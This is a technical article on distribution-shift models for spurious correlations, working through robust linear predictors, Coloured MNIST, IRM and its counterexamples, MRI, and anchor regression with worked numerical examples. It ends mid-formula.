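# How spurious correlations shift across environments: scalar, feature-specific and covariance models

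## What a shift model says, and three ways to write one

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the data and the label a model has to predict, which holds in the training data but can weaken, vanish or reverse elsewhere. Machine-learning models readily learn such links because they are as useful as any other evidence during training. The models can then fail on data from another hospital, country or year. Building a predictor that still works on such data requires an assumption about how the link can change, called a shift model. The simplest kind uses one number for the strength of the change. A second kind sets a separate amount for each feature, and a third also records which features change together. A predictor that is best under one of these assumptions can do badly under another.

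*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual illustration. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can do well in training by labelling green pictures "cow" and beige ones "camel". It then fails on a cow on a beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, with pasture in 80% of the cow pictures from one and 90% from the other. Each country is an environment, meaning a source or condition of data with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. The animal's shape is an invariant feature because its relation to the label is the same in both countries. The background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label varies across environments.

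Ordinary training by empirical risk minimization (ERM) ignores which country each photograph comes from and minimizes the average error over all of them. Green backgrounds lower that error in both countries, so the fitted model relies on them. Whether this is a mistake depends on how much the share of cows on pasture can change at test time. The background is a useful clue if the share always stays between 80% and 90%, but relying on it would cause many errors if the share fell to 10%. The robust risk accounts for this by taking the largest expected error over all the test distributions that the shift model allows. Data from the two training countries show that the share varies, but not how far it can go.

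Minimizing the largest error among the training environments does not remove the need for a shift model. Arjovsky and colleagues show this with a regression in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a weight of 1 in every environment. With both features, the weight on X₂ is σ²/(σ² + 1), where σ² is a noise variance that changes between environments, so the weight is 0.91 when σ² is 10 and 0.95 when it is 20. Under mild conditions, minimizing the worst training error amounts to minimizing some weighted average of the training errors. Minimizing any such average still puts a large weight on X₂, and nothing in the training data penalizes that.

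The problem also occurs outside small, skewed datasets. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from mistakes that OpenAI's GPT-4o made on ordinary questions about images and traced 124 of them to spurious features. In their illustration, a person's umbrella leads the model to guess rain despite visible sunlight. For each case, they generated ten new images with the misleading feature, then tested 15 vision-language models of that time. Every model scored about 30 to 50 percentage points lower on these images than on ordinary questions; o4-mini, the best of them, got 51% against 82%. The way cases were selected inflates the gap, because a case entered the benchmark only if at least one of three models did 30 points worse with the feature than without it. The models are also old now. The results are decent evidence that broad pretraining did not remove the problem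 by itself, but they don't show how often it occurs.

In *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022) define a shift model for classification in which only the distribution of the spurious attribute (here, the background) given the label may change. The proportions of the labels stay fixed, and so does the distribution of images given both label and background. They prove that the predictor with the lowest expected training error can be nearly perfect in training and still fail on another distribution that the model allows, so more data from the training distribution does not fix the problem. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) similarly defines core (invariant) features as those whose distribution given the label stays the same from training to test, and spurious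 features as those whose distribution given the label changes.

With two animals and two backgrounds, this kind of shift takes two numbers to describe, the share of cows on grass and the share of camels on grass. With ten two-valued attributes, it takes 2,046, because every combination of attributes needs its own probability under each label. A linear model keeps the count manageable and allows an exact formula for the best predictor.

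### The additive-shift model

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, use this model:

X = A + η

Y = β∗ᵀX + ξ

X is a vector of features and Y is the number to predict. A is the shift, a random vector, and only its distribution changes between environments. The vector η is the part of the features that has the same distribution in every environment, ξ is the noise in the label, and β∗ is a fixed vector of weights. A is independent of η and ξ, which both have mean zero.

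The model allows η and ξ to be correlated. This happens when a hidden cause influences both a feature and the label, or when the feature is an effect of the label. A spurious feature in this model has weight zero in β∗ but still predicts Y, because its η is correlated with ξ.

Although the shift enters only through X, it changes the distribution of the targets given the inputs as well as the distribution of the inputs. It is therefore not covariate shift, which *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines as a change in the distribution of the inputs while the distribution of the targets given the inputs stays the same. An observed value of X mixes A with η, and only η is informative about ξ. When A varies a lot, a high value of X is probably due more to A, so it is weaker evidence about ξ than the same value was before the shift.

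In a one-feature example from Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), *Causality-oriented robustness*, Y = 2X + ξ, and the noise terms η in X and ξ in Y each have variance 1 and have covariance 0.5. Without a shift, the best weight on X is 2.5, which is the causal weight of 2 plus 0.5 from the correlated noise. Adding a shift to X with mean 0.5 and variance 1 lowers the best weight for a line through the origin to about 2.22, so the same X calls for a different forecast of Y. If η and ξ were independent, the weight would stay at 2 and this would be covariate shift.

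To get from here to a robust predictor, one has to bound the shift. The bound is a positive semidefinite matrix M, the shift matrix, with

E[AAᵀ] ⪯ M.

The sign ⪯ means that M − E[AAᵀ] has no negative eigenvalue, so the mean squared shift of any weighted combination of the features is at most the bound M sets for that combination. This is a stronger condition than capping each feature's shift separately.

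The derivation is short. Take a predictor with weights β and write d = β − β∗. Its error on one example is ξ − dᵀ(A + η). Square this and average. The cross terms with A vanish, because A is independent of the noises and they have mean zero, which leaves

dᵀ(E[AAᵀ] + Ση)d − 2dᵀΣηξ + σξ²,

where Ση is the covariance matrix of η, Σηξ is the vector of covariances between η and ξ, and σξ² is the variance of ξ. Only the first term depends on the environment, and it is largest when E[AAᵀ] equals M. So the robust risk is the same expression with M in place of E[AAᵀ]. Setting its gradient to zero gives (M + Ση)d = Σηξ, and hence the robust predictor

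β = β∗ + (M + Ση)⁻¹Σηξ.

Its robust risk is σξ² − Σηξᵀ(M + Ση)⁻¹Σηξ.

The formula gives the ordinary least-squares fit for an environment whose shift has second moment exactly M, so choosing M means choosing which hypothetical environment to fit. With M = 0, it gives the least-squares fit for unshifted data. As M grows in every direction, the second term disappears and only β∗ remains. ERM on pooled environments is the robust predictor for an M equal to the average shift seen in training, so it guards only against shifts up to that size.

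Using the formula requires knowing β∗ and the noise covariances. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data from the training distributions would determine it uniquely. When the test shift is in directions that never varied in training, the robust risk is only partially identifiable, meaning that the data narrow it to a set of possible values. Under the model, the shift also cannot act directly on the label or on hidden causes. Shen and colleagues remove that restriction by bounding the noise of the features and the label jointly. In their example where the label itself shifts, the error of β∗ is no longer constant and grows with the shift.

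### Means and covariances both enter M

The second moment of the shift is E[AAᵀ] = Σ + μμᵀ, where μ is the mean of A and Σ is its covariance matrix. In the one-feature example above, a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1 give a second moment of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. A new measuring device that reads every value too high changes μ, while one whose errors are random but average zero changes Σ. For a linear predictor without an adjustable intercept, the squared error depends on the shift only through this sum, so Σ and μμᵀ are interchangeable in the robust risk.

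Mean shifts and changes in covariance can produce different matrices. A mean shift in one environment always contributes a matrix of rank one. If it moves two features by 2 each, the contribution has 4 in every cell, the same as a random shift with variance 4 shared by both features. A single mean shift can't make two features vary independently. That requires a change in covariance, or several environments whose means shift in different directions. For example, two environments with mean shifts (2, 2) and (2, −2) average to a diagonal matrix with 4 and 4. A method that uses only the means can therefore miss shifts that are clearly visible in the variances.

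### One number, a diagonal, or a full matrix

In the scalar model, M = γM₀, where the matrix M₀ is fixed in advance and the shift strength γ is the only free number. M₀ usually comes from the training environments. *Anchor regression* (2018) takes it from the differences in their means, while DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients), by Shen and colleagues, uses both means and covariances. M₀ can contain many correlations between features. The assumption is that a future shift will be a larger or smaller copy of a pattern already seen.

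*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) builds such a model from two environments. It bounds the joint second moments of features and label by their average over the two environments plus γ/2 times a fixed matrix built from the difference between the environments. For every linear predictor, the worst-case error under this bound is exactly the average of its errors in the two environments plus γ/2 times a penalty built from the same difference. The result requires only finite second moments, not a linear data-generating process or an unshifted reference environment. This makes it more general, but the guarantee covers only distributions that satisfy the bound, and one still needs some reason to think the next environment will be among them.

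The feature-specific model makes M diagonal, so each feature shifts by its own amount, unrelated to the shifts in other features. Rothenhäusler, Heinze and colleagues (2015) also assume a diagonal form in *backShift*, but to learn which variables cause which from data in several environments. They allow each variable its own shift variance in each environment but require shifts at different variables to be uncorrelated, and they call this a key assumption for identifying the causal structure.

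The diagonal assumption in *backShift* does not always carry over to prediction. It applies to the shifts as they first act on the variables, before a change in one variable affects the others. The vector A in the additive-shift model is the total change in the features after those effects. If one feature influences another, a shift in the first also moves the second, so the second moment of A has off-diagonal entries even though the original shifts were unrelated. A diagonal M is then wrong, however well its diagonal is estimated.

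The covariance model lets M be any positive semidefinite matrix, including the off-diagonal entries that describe which features move together. DRIG-A+, an extension of DRIG by Shen and colleagues, moves toward this model by replacing γ with a matrix of tuning parameters, which changes the shape of the permitted shifts as well as their size. They propose choosing that matrix using either prior knowledge or a large unlabelled sample and a small labelled one from the test environment.

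For ten spurious features, the scalar model has 1 free parameter, the feature-specific model has 10, and the covariance model has 55 (10 variances and 45 covariances). The extra parameters are useful only if they change the predictor enough to matter and can be estimated from the data. A small example is enough to check the first condition.

### A constructed example with two features

This example uses made-up numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. It has two spurious features with β∗ = 0, so neither has a stable effect on the label. The features' noises are uncorrelated with each other, and each has variance 1 (Ση = I). Each has covariance 0.6 with the label's noise, which also has variance 1. The training data contain no shift.

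ERM gives each feature a weight of 0.6 and has an error of 0.28 in this environment. Ignoring both features gives an error of 1 in every environment. Using the spurious features therefore greatly reduces error as long as their correlations don't shift.

Suppose that at test time the first feature shifts with variance 8 and the second does not shift, so the true matrix is diag(8, 0). ERM's error rises to 3.16, about three times the error of using no features. A scalar guard with M = 8I, which assumes both features shift equally, cuts both weights to 0.067 and has an error of 0.88. The correct diagonal guard cuts only the first weight and leaves the second at 0.6, for an error of 0.60. The scalar guard does worse here because its base matrix M₀ is the identity. With M₀ = diag(1, 0), scaling by a single number would have done as well as the diagonal guard.

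Now let both features shift, each with variance 4. If they always shift by the same amount in the same direction, the off-diagonal entry of M is 4. If they always shift by the same amount in opposite directions, it is −4. The diagonal is the same in both cases. The table gives the expected squared error of each predictor under all three shifts.

| Predictor (weights) | Only feature 1 shifts | Both move together | They move oppositely |
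|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (0.6, 0.6) | 3.16 | 6.04 | 0.28 |
| Ignore both (0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Guard with 8I (0.067, 0.067) | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Guard with 4I (0.12, 0.12) | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Best for that shift | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.28 |

The variances of the two shifts add up to 8 in every column, yet the best achievable error runs from 0.28 to 0.92.

The last two columns differ because the shifts affect the sum of the features differently. Both features have the same covariance with the label's noise, so all the useful information lies in their sum. If the features move in opposite directions, the shifts cancel in the sum, and ERM's equal weights are already the best possible. Each feature on its own is spurious, but the sum belongs to the invariant subspace, the set of feature directions whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. If the features move together,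 the shifts add up in the sum. The difference between the features is then stable, but it is useless because its covariance with the label's noise is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.

A diagonal model treats these cases identically. With a variance of 4 in each feature, it sets both weights to 0.12. The resulting error is 0.97 when the features move together, where 0.92 was possible, and 0.74 when they move oppositely, where 0.28 was possible. The error bound can also fail even though the diagonal entries are correct. For M = 4I, the formula gives a maximum error of 0.86, but the mean squared shift of the features' sum is 16 when they move together, and M = 4I allows only 8. An equal diagonal bound holds in that case only if both entries are raised to 8, which gives an error of 0.85 instead of 0.28 if the features turn out to move oppositely.

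## One flip probability: the Coloured MNIST test

With only one spurious feature, there is no relation between different features' shifts to model, and a single number can describe the whole change between environments. Coloured MNIST is the best-known dataset of this kind. Arjovsky and colleagues built it to test invariant risk minimization (IRM), their method for learning a predictor that uses only invariant features.

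Coloured MNIST modifies MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each image gets the label 0 if it shows a digit from 0 to 4, and 1 if it shows a digit from 5 to 9. A random 25% of the labels are flipped. Images labelled 1 are then coloured red and those labelled 0 green, except that each image has a probability p of getting the other colour. This flip probability is 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment.

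### Why ERM follows the colour

The rule "red means 1" is right with probability 1 − p, so its accuracy is 90% and 80% in the two training environments, or 85% on average. A classifier that identifies every digit correctly gets only 75%, because a quarter of the labels are wrong. In the test environment, the colour rule's accuracy drops to 10%, while the digit classifier still gets 75%.

Using both clues doesn't change this. The choice between them matters only when they disagree. The probability that the colour is right and the shape wrong is (1 − p) × 0.25, and the probability of the reverse is p × 0.75. In the pooled training data p is 0.15, so these are 0.21 and 0.11, and the best rule follows the colour. The two probabilities are equal at p = 0.25, and between 0.25 and 0.75 the best rule follows the shape. Above 0.75 it predicts the opposite of what the colour indicates, which would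 be right 90% of the time at test.

As with the cows on pasture, whether ERM learns the wrong rule depends on which values p can take. If p stays below 0.25, the colour rule is more accurate than the shape rule in every environment. If p can take even one value between 0.25 and 0.75, the shape rule has the lowest worst-case error, because it is 75% accurate in every environment and no predictor can do better at that value.

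### What stays fixed when p changes

Coloured MNIST is a special case of the classification shift model that Yi and colleagues call correlation shift. With P for the training distribution, Y for the label, Z for the spurious attribute and X for the input, the permitted test distributions are

{Q : Q(Y) = P(Y) and Q(X | Y, Z) = P(X | Y, Z)}.

For Coloured MNIST, this means that red images labelled 1 look the same at test as in training, and only their share changes. The general definition allows a separate flip probability for each label, but Coloured MNIST uses the same p for both. The label determines whether a flip turns green into red or red into green, so a colour flip is not the kind of additive shift that the matrix M bounds.

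Waterbirds, another common benchmark, relies on the same assumption. Its photographs show waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds, which makes four groups. The error under any new mix of the groups is a weighted average of the four group errors, so the worst group's error is an upper bound for every mix. The bound holds only if the distribution of pictures within each group stays the same. Darker photographs or new species of waterbird could push the error above this bound, as thicker pen strokes could in Coloured MNIST.

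Yi and colleagues prove that, under correlation shift, a model has the same expected error under every permitted Q if its output is independent of Z given Y. For other models, they prove that the expected test error can differ from the expected training error by at most the conditional spurious variation. To calculate this, they find the largest difference in average error between two values of Z for each label, then average over the labels. If each wrong answer counts as an error of 1, the colour rule has the maximum variation of 1, because it is always right when the colour matches the label and always wrong when it doesn't. The shape rule has a variation of 0, because it is wrong 25% of the time for either colour.

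Measuring the variation this way requires knowing which attribute is spurious. IRM needs only to know which environment each example comes from.

### IRM and its practical version

IRM splits a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. It requires the same w to be optimal on top of Φ in every training environment. It selects the predictor with the lowest total training error among those that satisfy this constraint.

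For squared error and cross-entropy, the constraint requires the average label for a given value of Φ to be the same in every environment where that value occurs. Colour fails because a red image has label 1 with probability 0.9 in one training environment and 0.8 in the other. Shape passes because it matches the label with probability 0.75 in both. IRM therefore cannot use colour, even though colour lowers the training error.

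The constraint is hard to use directly because checking it means solving a separate optimization problem for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a simpler version, IRMv1. It fixes w at the number 1, lets Φ be the whole predictor, and minimizes the sum over environments of

Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · [d/dw Rᵉ(w · Φ) at w = 1]²,

where Rᵉ is the error in environment e. The derivative is zero when multiplying all the outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the error in that environment. The weight λ controls how strongly the penalty counts, and λ = 0 gives ERM. IRMv1 thus checks for one kind of improvement, rescaling, where the full constraint rules out every kind. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether a predictor that isn't invariant could pass the weaker check and also have a low training error.

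Their results from 2019, averaged over ten runs of small networks, made the method famous:

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM (IRMv1) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

ERM's training accuracy is above the 85% that the best rule gets on fresh data, so the network had probably memorized some of the flipped labels. IRM came within about six points of a model given no colour information. But Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings partly by its accuracy in the test environment. IRM's 66.9% is evidence that it can find a good predictor, but someone without test data might not have chosen the same settings.

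### A predictor that passes the check and still uses colour

Kamath and colleagues reduce each image to two bits, shape S and colour C, which removes the difficulty of recognising images. S, C and the label Y each take the values −1 and 1. S disagrees with Y with probability α, which is the same in every environment, and C disagrees with Y with probability p. The analysis also assumes unlimited data, so any failure comes from the method.

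With squared error, the derivative in the IRMv1 penalty is zero when E[f²] = E[fY], where f is the predictor. Take f = uS + vC, and write s = 1 − 2α and c = 1 − 2p for the correlations of shape and colour with the label. The condition becomes

u² + v² − us = vc(1 − 2us).

The equation has to hold for at least two different values of c. One way is to set v = 0, which leaves the shape predictor (u = s) and the predictor that always outputs 0. The other is to set u = 1/(2s), which makes the bracket zero and removes c from the equation. Then v² = 1/2 − 1/(4s²), so v is not zero and the predictor uses colour, but it still passes the check for every possible p.

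The extra solutions exist only if s² is greater than 1/2, that is, when α is below about 0.146 or above about 0.854. In the original dataset α is 0.25, so they don't arise and the penalty works as intended. It can fail when the labels are cleaner. Kamath and colleagues take α = 0.1 and training environments with p at 0.2 and 0.25, so shape is now a better clue than colour. The table gives half the mean squared error of each predictor.

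| Predictor | p = 0.2 (training) | p = 0.25 (training) | p = 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Shape only (full IRM) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, λ → ∞ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 selects the colour-using solution because it has a lower training error than the shape predictor, and this solution performs worse than ERM at test. When shape and colour both indicate label 1, it outputs 0.96. The true average label in that case is 0.95 and 0.93 in the two training environments but 0 at test. Increasing λ makes this worse because the solution relies more on colour as it moves away from ERM.

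The failure affects the model's confidence but not its decisions. If we take the sign of the output as the predicted label, the first three predictors in the table all follow the shape and are right 90% of the time at any p, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them.

More environments would not remove the extra solutions. The derivative in the penalty has the form F + pG, where F and G depend on the predictor but not on p. If it is zero for two values of p, then F and G are both zero, so it is zero for every p. Two environments therefore determine which predictors pass IRMv1's check. They also determine which pass the full IRM constraint, namely the shape predictor and the constant 0. The best invariant predictor is thus identifiable from two environments, but IRMv1 can fail to return it. Adding environments can change which solution IRMv1 returns only by changing the average training error,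 and IRMv1 still returns the colour-using solution while the average p is below about 0.29.

This identifiability depends on α staying fixed. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments, indexed by one number, in which p first rises to 0.3 while α stays at 0.1, and then α rises towards 1 while p stays at 0.3. Shape looks invariant across any number of training environments from the first stretch, but it fails in the second. Describing the environments with one number is therefore not enough, because a scalar model must also assume that the shift continues along the path seen in training.

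Their second counterexample applies even to the full IRM constraint, and shows that a feature's error can vary across environments even when its relation to the label is stable. Two features both have a stable relation to the label, so a predictor based on either one is invariant. The first feature has the same error in every environment. The second is uninformative when it equals 0, which happens more often in some environments than in others. If it is rarely 0 in the training environments, IRM selects it, and in the worst test environments the resulting predictor does no better than always predicting 0.

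The evidence from real networks on coloured digits is more mixed. Kamath and colleagues ran each method 100 times with random settings. IRMv1 clearly beat ERM on the original dataset. On the counterexample the two did about equally well, although the theory predicts that exact IRMv1 solutions do worse than ERM. IRMv1 did visibly worse than ERM in a variant where colour was the invariant feature and the network processed colour and shape separately. Sampling noise is also a problem. When Kamath and colleagues changed the probabilities in three environments by at most 0.005, to imitate finite samples, only the constant predictor 0 still passed the check exactly.

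IRM was also unreliable in other tests. Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation*, found that small changes to the optimal regressor can make IRMv1 unstable and worse than ERM in new environments. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes a version of Coloured MNIST with two colours per label, where IRM did no better than ERM under two ways of forming environments. This is unsurprising if the labels shared no colours, because colour would then predict the label perfectly in every training environment, and a classifier that relied on it would satisfy IRM's constraint.

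### Holding the output fixed given the label

IRM keeps the average label given the output, E[Y | f(X)], the same across environments. In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), Huh and Baidya proposed MRI ("mirror reflected IRM"), which instead keeps the average output given the label, E[f(X) | Y], the same.

They attribute IRMv1's failure to comparing environments indirectly. IRMv1 requires E[fY] to equal E[f²] within each environment, but E[f²] can differ between environments, so E[fY] can too. The practical version of MRI compares environments directly by requiring E[fY] to be the same in all of them. In the two-bit problem, E[fY] is us + vc. Two environments with different c give the same value only if v = 0, so the predictor cannot use colour and no extra solutions remain. The constraint is also linear in the weights, so a linear predictor with a convex loss has no bad local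 minima.

For linear problems, Huh and Baidya prove that the practical version removes every spurious feature if there are more training environments than spurious dimensions and those features' correlations with the label vary in sufficiently different directions. The labels and the invariant features must also each have the same distribution in every environment.

That last condition is stricter than anything IRM needs, and Arjovsky and colleagues had already noted the trade-off. They observed that matching features given the label would solve Coloured MNIST, because the mix of digits never changes there, but would fail if it did. For example, suppose half the digits are high (5 to 9) in one environment and 70% are in another. A shape predictor that outputs 1 for high digits and −1 for low ones is right 75% of the time in both. But its average output for images labelled 1 rises from 0.5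 to 0.75, so the full MRI condition rejects it. (The practical version happens to accept it, since E[fY] is 0.5 in both.)

In the experiments, the choice of optimizer mattered at least as much as the choice of principle. On the original Coloured MNIST, IRMv1 got 23% test accuracy with the usual penalty and 66% with a more stable way of enforcing the constraint, while MRI got 63% and 65%. On a version with 10% label noise, the more stable optimizer gave nearly equal accuracies, 91% for IRMv1 and 90% for MRI. MRI's test cross-entropy was much lower, 0.29 against 0.47, so it predicted better probabilities without making better decisions, which fits the two-bit analysis. Both methods also need the environments' inputs to overlap substantially. On VLCS and Terra Incognita, two image benchmarks without substantial overlap, neither method improved significantly on ERM.

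### What one flip probability cannot test

Coloured MNIST has only one spurious feature, so the scalar, feature-specific and covariance models coincide. A method can therefore do well on the test without handling the differences between these models.

Suppose the images also had a coloured border that predicted the label. At test, the correlation between the digit's colour and the label might reverse while the border stayed reliable. A method that ignored both would lose a useful clue. Coloured MNIST can't measure that loss because its only spurious feature is the digit's colour, and that correlation always reverses at test.

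Coloured MNIST also can't test whether two clues fail together. Suppose colour and border are each wrong 20% of the time, shape is wrong 25% of the time, and a predictor takes a majority vote of the three. If the three clues fail independently given the label, the vote is wrong 12% of the time. If colour and border always fail on the same images, they outvote shape whenever they are wrong, and the error is 20%. Each clue's flip probability is the same in both cases.

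## One strength along known directions: anchor regression

Anchor regression applies the scalar model to several features at once. Differences between the training environments fix the shape of the shift, and the user chooses only its strength γ. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen, Bühlmann and Peters proposed the method in *Anchor regression*. It uses an observed variable, the anchor, that marks where the differences come from, such as a hospital, a day or an experimental batch. Nothing else in the system may influence the anchor. The method needs it for training but not for prediction.

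### The penalty

Take environments as the anchor, and centre the features and the label so that their pooled means are zero. For a predictor with weights β, the residual is the label minus the prediction. Let μₑ(β) be the mean residual in environment e, σₑ²(β) the variance of the residual around that mean, and wₑ the environment's share of the data. Anchor regression chooses the β that minimizes

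Σₑ wₑσₑ²(β) + γ Σₑ wₑμₑ(β)².

The term multiplied by γ measures the part of the residual that the anchor explains. It is large when predictions are usually too high in one hospital and too low in another. For a continuous anchor, the explained part comes from a linear regression of the residual on the anchor instead of from the environment means.

Anchor regression needs only ordinary least squares, fitted to transformed data. The transformation moves each environment's means of X and Y √γ times as far from the pooled means and leaves the variation within environments unchanged. With γ = 4, the environment means are twice as far apart as in the original data.

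### From γ = 0 to infinity

At γ = 0, the loss does not depend on differences between environment means. Statisticians call this partialling out the anchor. It gives the same weights on X as a least-squares regression of Y on both X and the anchor (Kook, Sick and Bühlmann, 2021, *Distributional Anchor Regression*). At γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the result is ERM.

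As γ goes to infinity, the mean residual has to be as close to zero as possible in every environment. This limit is two-stage least squares, the usual estimator for instrumental variables. An instrument is a variable that affects the label only through the features. If the anchor is a valid instrument and moves the features in enough different directions, the limit gives the causal weights. Economists have used this family of estimators, called K-class, since the 1950s. According to *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (Bühlmann and Ćevid, 2020), the main purpose of these estimators was to reduce the large variance of two-stage least squares, not to protect against shifts.

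An example from *Anchor regression* has one feature and two equally common environments, which shift X by +1 and −1. A hidden cause H affects both X and Y:

X = shift + H + ε₁

Y = X + 2H + ε₂

H, ε₁ and ε₂ are independent with variance 1. The causal weight of X is 1, but X also carries information about H, so a larger weight predicts better when X has not shifted. Minimizing the penalized loss gives a weight of (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). The table shows the expected squared error for test shifts of different sizes.

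| Predictor (weight) | No shift | Shift of 1 | Shift of √5 ≈ 2.24 | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 (2.00) | 3.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 28.00 |
| γ = 1 (1.67) | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| γ = 5 (1.29) | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| γ → ∞ (1.00) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal weight has the same error whatever the shift, but on unshifted data that error is two-thirds higher than the lowest possible. It beats γ = 5 only when the shift is larger than about 3.5, compared with 1 in training. A large γ is therefore worth the extra error on unshifted data only if large shifts are a real possibility.

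### Why the penalized loss is a worst-case error

The main theorem of *Anchor regression* assumes a linear system in which the features, the label and any hidden causes can all affect one another. Environment e adds a constant vector δₑ to this system, and the noise ε has the same distribution everywhere. The vector δₑ can include entries for the label and the hidden causes, whereas the additive-shift model described earlier only lets the features shift. Let M₀ = Σₑ wₑδₑδₑᵀ be the second moment of the training shifts. For every β, the theorem states that the penalized loss equals the largest expected squared error over all test shifts v with

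E[vvᵀ] ⪯ γM₀.

This follows from writing the residual as a linear combination of noise and shift, cᵀ(ε + v), where c depends on β and the system's unknown coefficients. The cross terms vanish, as in the additive-shift model, so the expected squared error is E[(cᵀε)²] + cᵀE[vvᵀ]c. The largest possible value of the last term is γcᵀM₀c.

Both parts can be computed from the training data. In environment e the shift is the constant δₑ, so the mean residual is cᵀδₑ and the variation around it is cᵀε. Hence cᵀM₀c is the weighted average of the squared mean residuals, and E[(cᵀε)²] is the average variance within environments. Multiplying the first by γ and adding the second gives the penalized loss.

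### Finding the robust predictor without the causal weights

The proof doesn't require the value of c, so the robust predictor can be identifiable even when the causal weights are not. Bühlmann and Ćevid note that the causal weights are no longer identifiable when the anchor can act directly on the label or on hidden causes.

The one-feature example shows how this happens if all the noise is normally distributed. The same training data also fit a model with no hidden cause, a causal weight of 2, and environments that act on the label directly:

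Y = 2X − shift + e,

where e has variance 3 and is independent of X and the shift. No amount of data from the two environments can tell whether the causal weight is 1 or 2. Yet both models predict the same outcome if the environments move further apart: the means of X and Y go from ±1 to ±√γ. They therefore give the same worst-case error for every β and the same robust predictor for every γ.

The models predict different results if something shifts X alone. In the original model, this is a larger version of the training shift, but in the alternative it is a new kind of shift that the guarantee does not cover, because X and the label's own equation always moved together in training. The user therefore gets a guarantee for larger versions of the training shifts without learning exactly which interventions they were. Kostin and colleagues likewise find that, when γ times the training moment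 bounds the test shift, the training data determine both the robust risk and the predictor.

The causal weights can also be the wrong target for prediction. In an example from *Anchor regression* where the test shift acts on the hidden cause, the causal weight had a higher error than partialling out, ERM or anchor regression with γ = 5 at every shift size shown.

### What the single number leaves fixed

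The permitted constant shifts form an ellipsoid. M₀ determines its shape, and raising γ only stretches it by √γ in every direction. If the training shifts were four times as large in temperature as in humidity, the largest permitted temperature shift is four times the largest permitted humidity shift at every γ.

Unlike DRIG, anchor regression ignores differences in covariance, so it doesn't protect against shifts in directions where the environments' means never differed, however large γ is. Suppose the only anchor shifts a feature by 1 and a hidden cause by 2. Anchor regression then protects only against shifts in the ratio 1:2. With a second anchor that shifts the feature alone, a large enough γ would protect against any given combination of shifts in the two. But adding anchors can make the predictor needlessly conservative if the shifts they protect against won't recur.

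With many environments and few features, there may be no β whose mean residual is zero in every environment. In that case, every predictor's worst-case error grows without limit as γ rises, so none is safe against arbitrarily large shifts, even in the directions seen in training. One can check on the training data whether such a β exists.

### Choosing γ

Because γ scales squared shifts, γ = 4 covers shifts up to twice as large as those in training. The size of future shifts is usually unknown, so another option is to choose γ by deciding what share of environments the predictor should serve well. If the features, label and anchor are jointly normal, the penalized loss is a quantile of the error across values of the anchor. Minimizing the 95% quantile of the error requires γ = 3.84, which is the 95% quantile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

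Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise against relying on this formula when the data are not normal. In *Anchor regression*, they tested the method on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., with each day as an environment and the weather as the features. A γ of about 2 gave the lowest 90% quantile of the daily error, but the formula gives 2.7. For the 5% quantile, the best γ was about 0.35, but the formula gives 0.004. The best γ reduced the 90% quantile by 10% compared with least squares. This figure is somewhat optimistic because they chose γ on the same held-out days they used to measure the improvement.

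They recommend cross-validation that holds out whole environments and picks the γ that minimizes a chosen quantile of the error. This assumes that future environments will differ from the training environments much as the training environments differ from each other. With only a few environments, an upper quantile is hard to estimate. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) instead uses the average error over held-out environments, although the method is meant to improve the worst case. The best γ in that study also depended on how much ordinary regularization the model had, so knowing the likely size of the shifts would not have been enough to set it.

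If the solutions for γ = 0 and γ → ∞ agree, every γ in between gives the same solution. If some predictor also has zero mean residual in every environment, the error of the shared solution stays constant however far the data shift in the training directions.

### A rare shift in another direction

M₀ is an average, so it can misrepresent shifts that are large but rare. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, gives an example with two spurious features, which don't affect the label but carry noisy information about two hidden causes of it. The shift is (1, 0) or (−1, 0) in 90% of the data and (0, 3) or (0, −3) in the other 10%, with both signs equally common. The second moment is therefore 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the first feature and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 for the second.

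As measured by M₀, the two features shift equally. To cover the rare shift, 0.9γ must be at least 9, so γ must be at least 10. The guard then also covers a shift of (3, 0), which is three times as large as any shift in the first feature during training. Both weights become very small, even though only the second feature shifted that far in training.

Londschien's solution is to replace the average of the squared mean residuals with their conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction α of the environments. The loss becomes

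Σₑ wₑσₑ²(β) + γ CVaR_α(μₑ(β)²),

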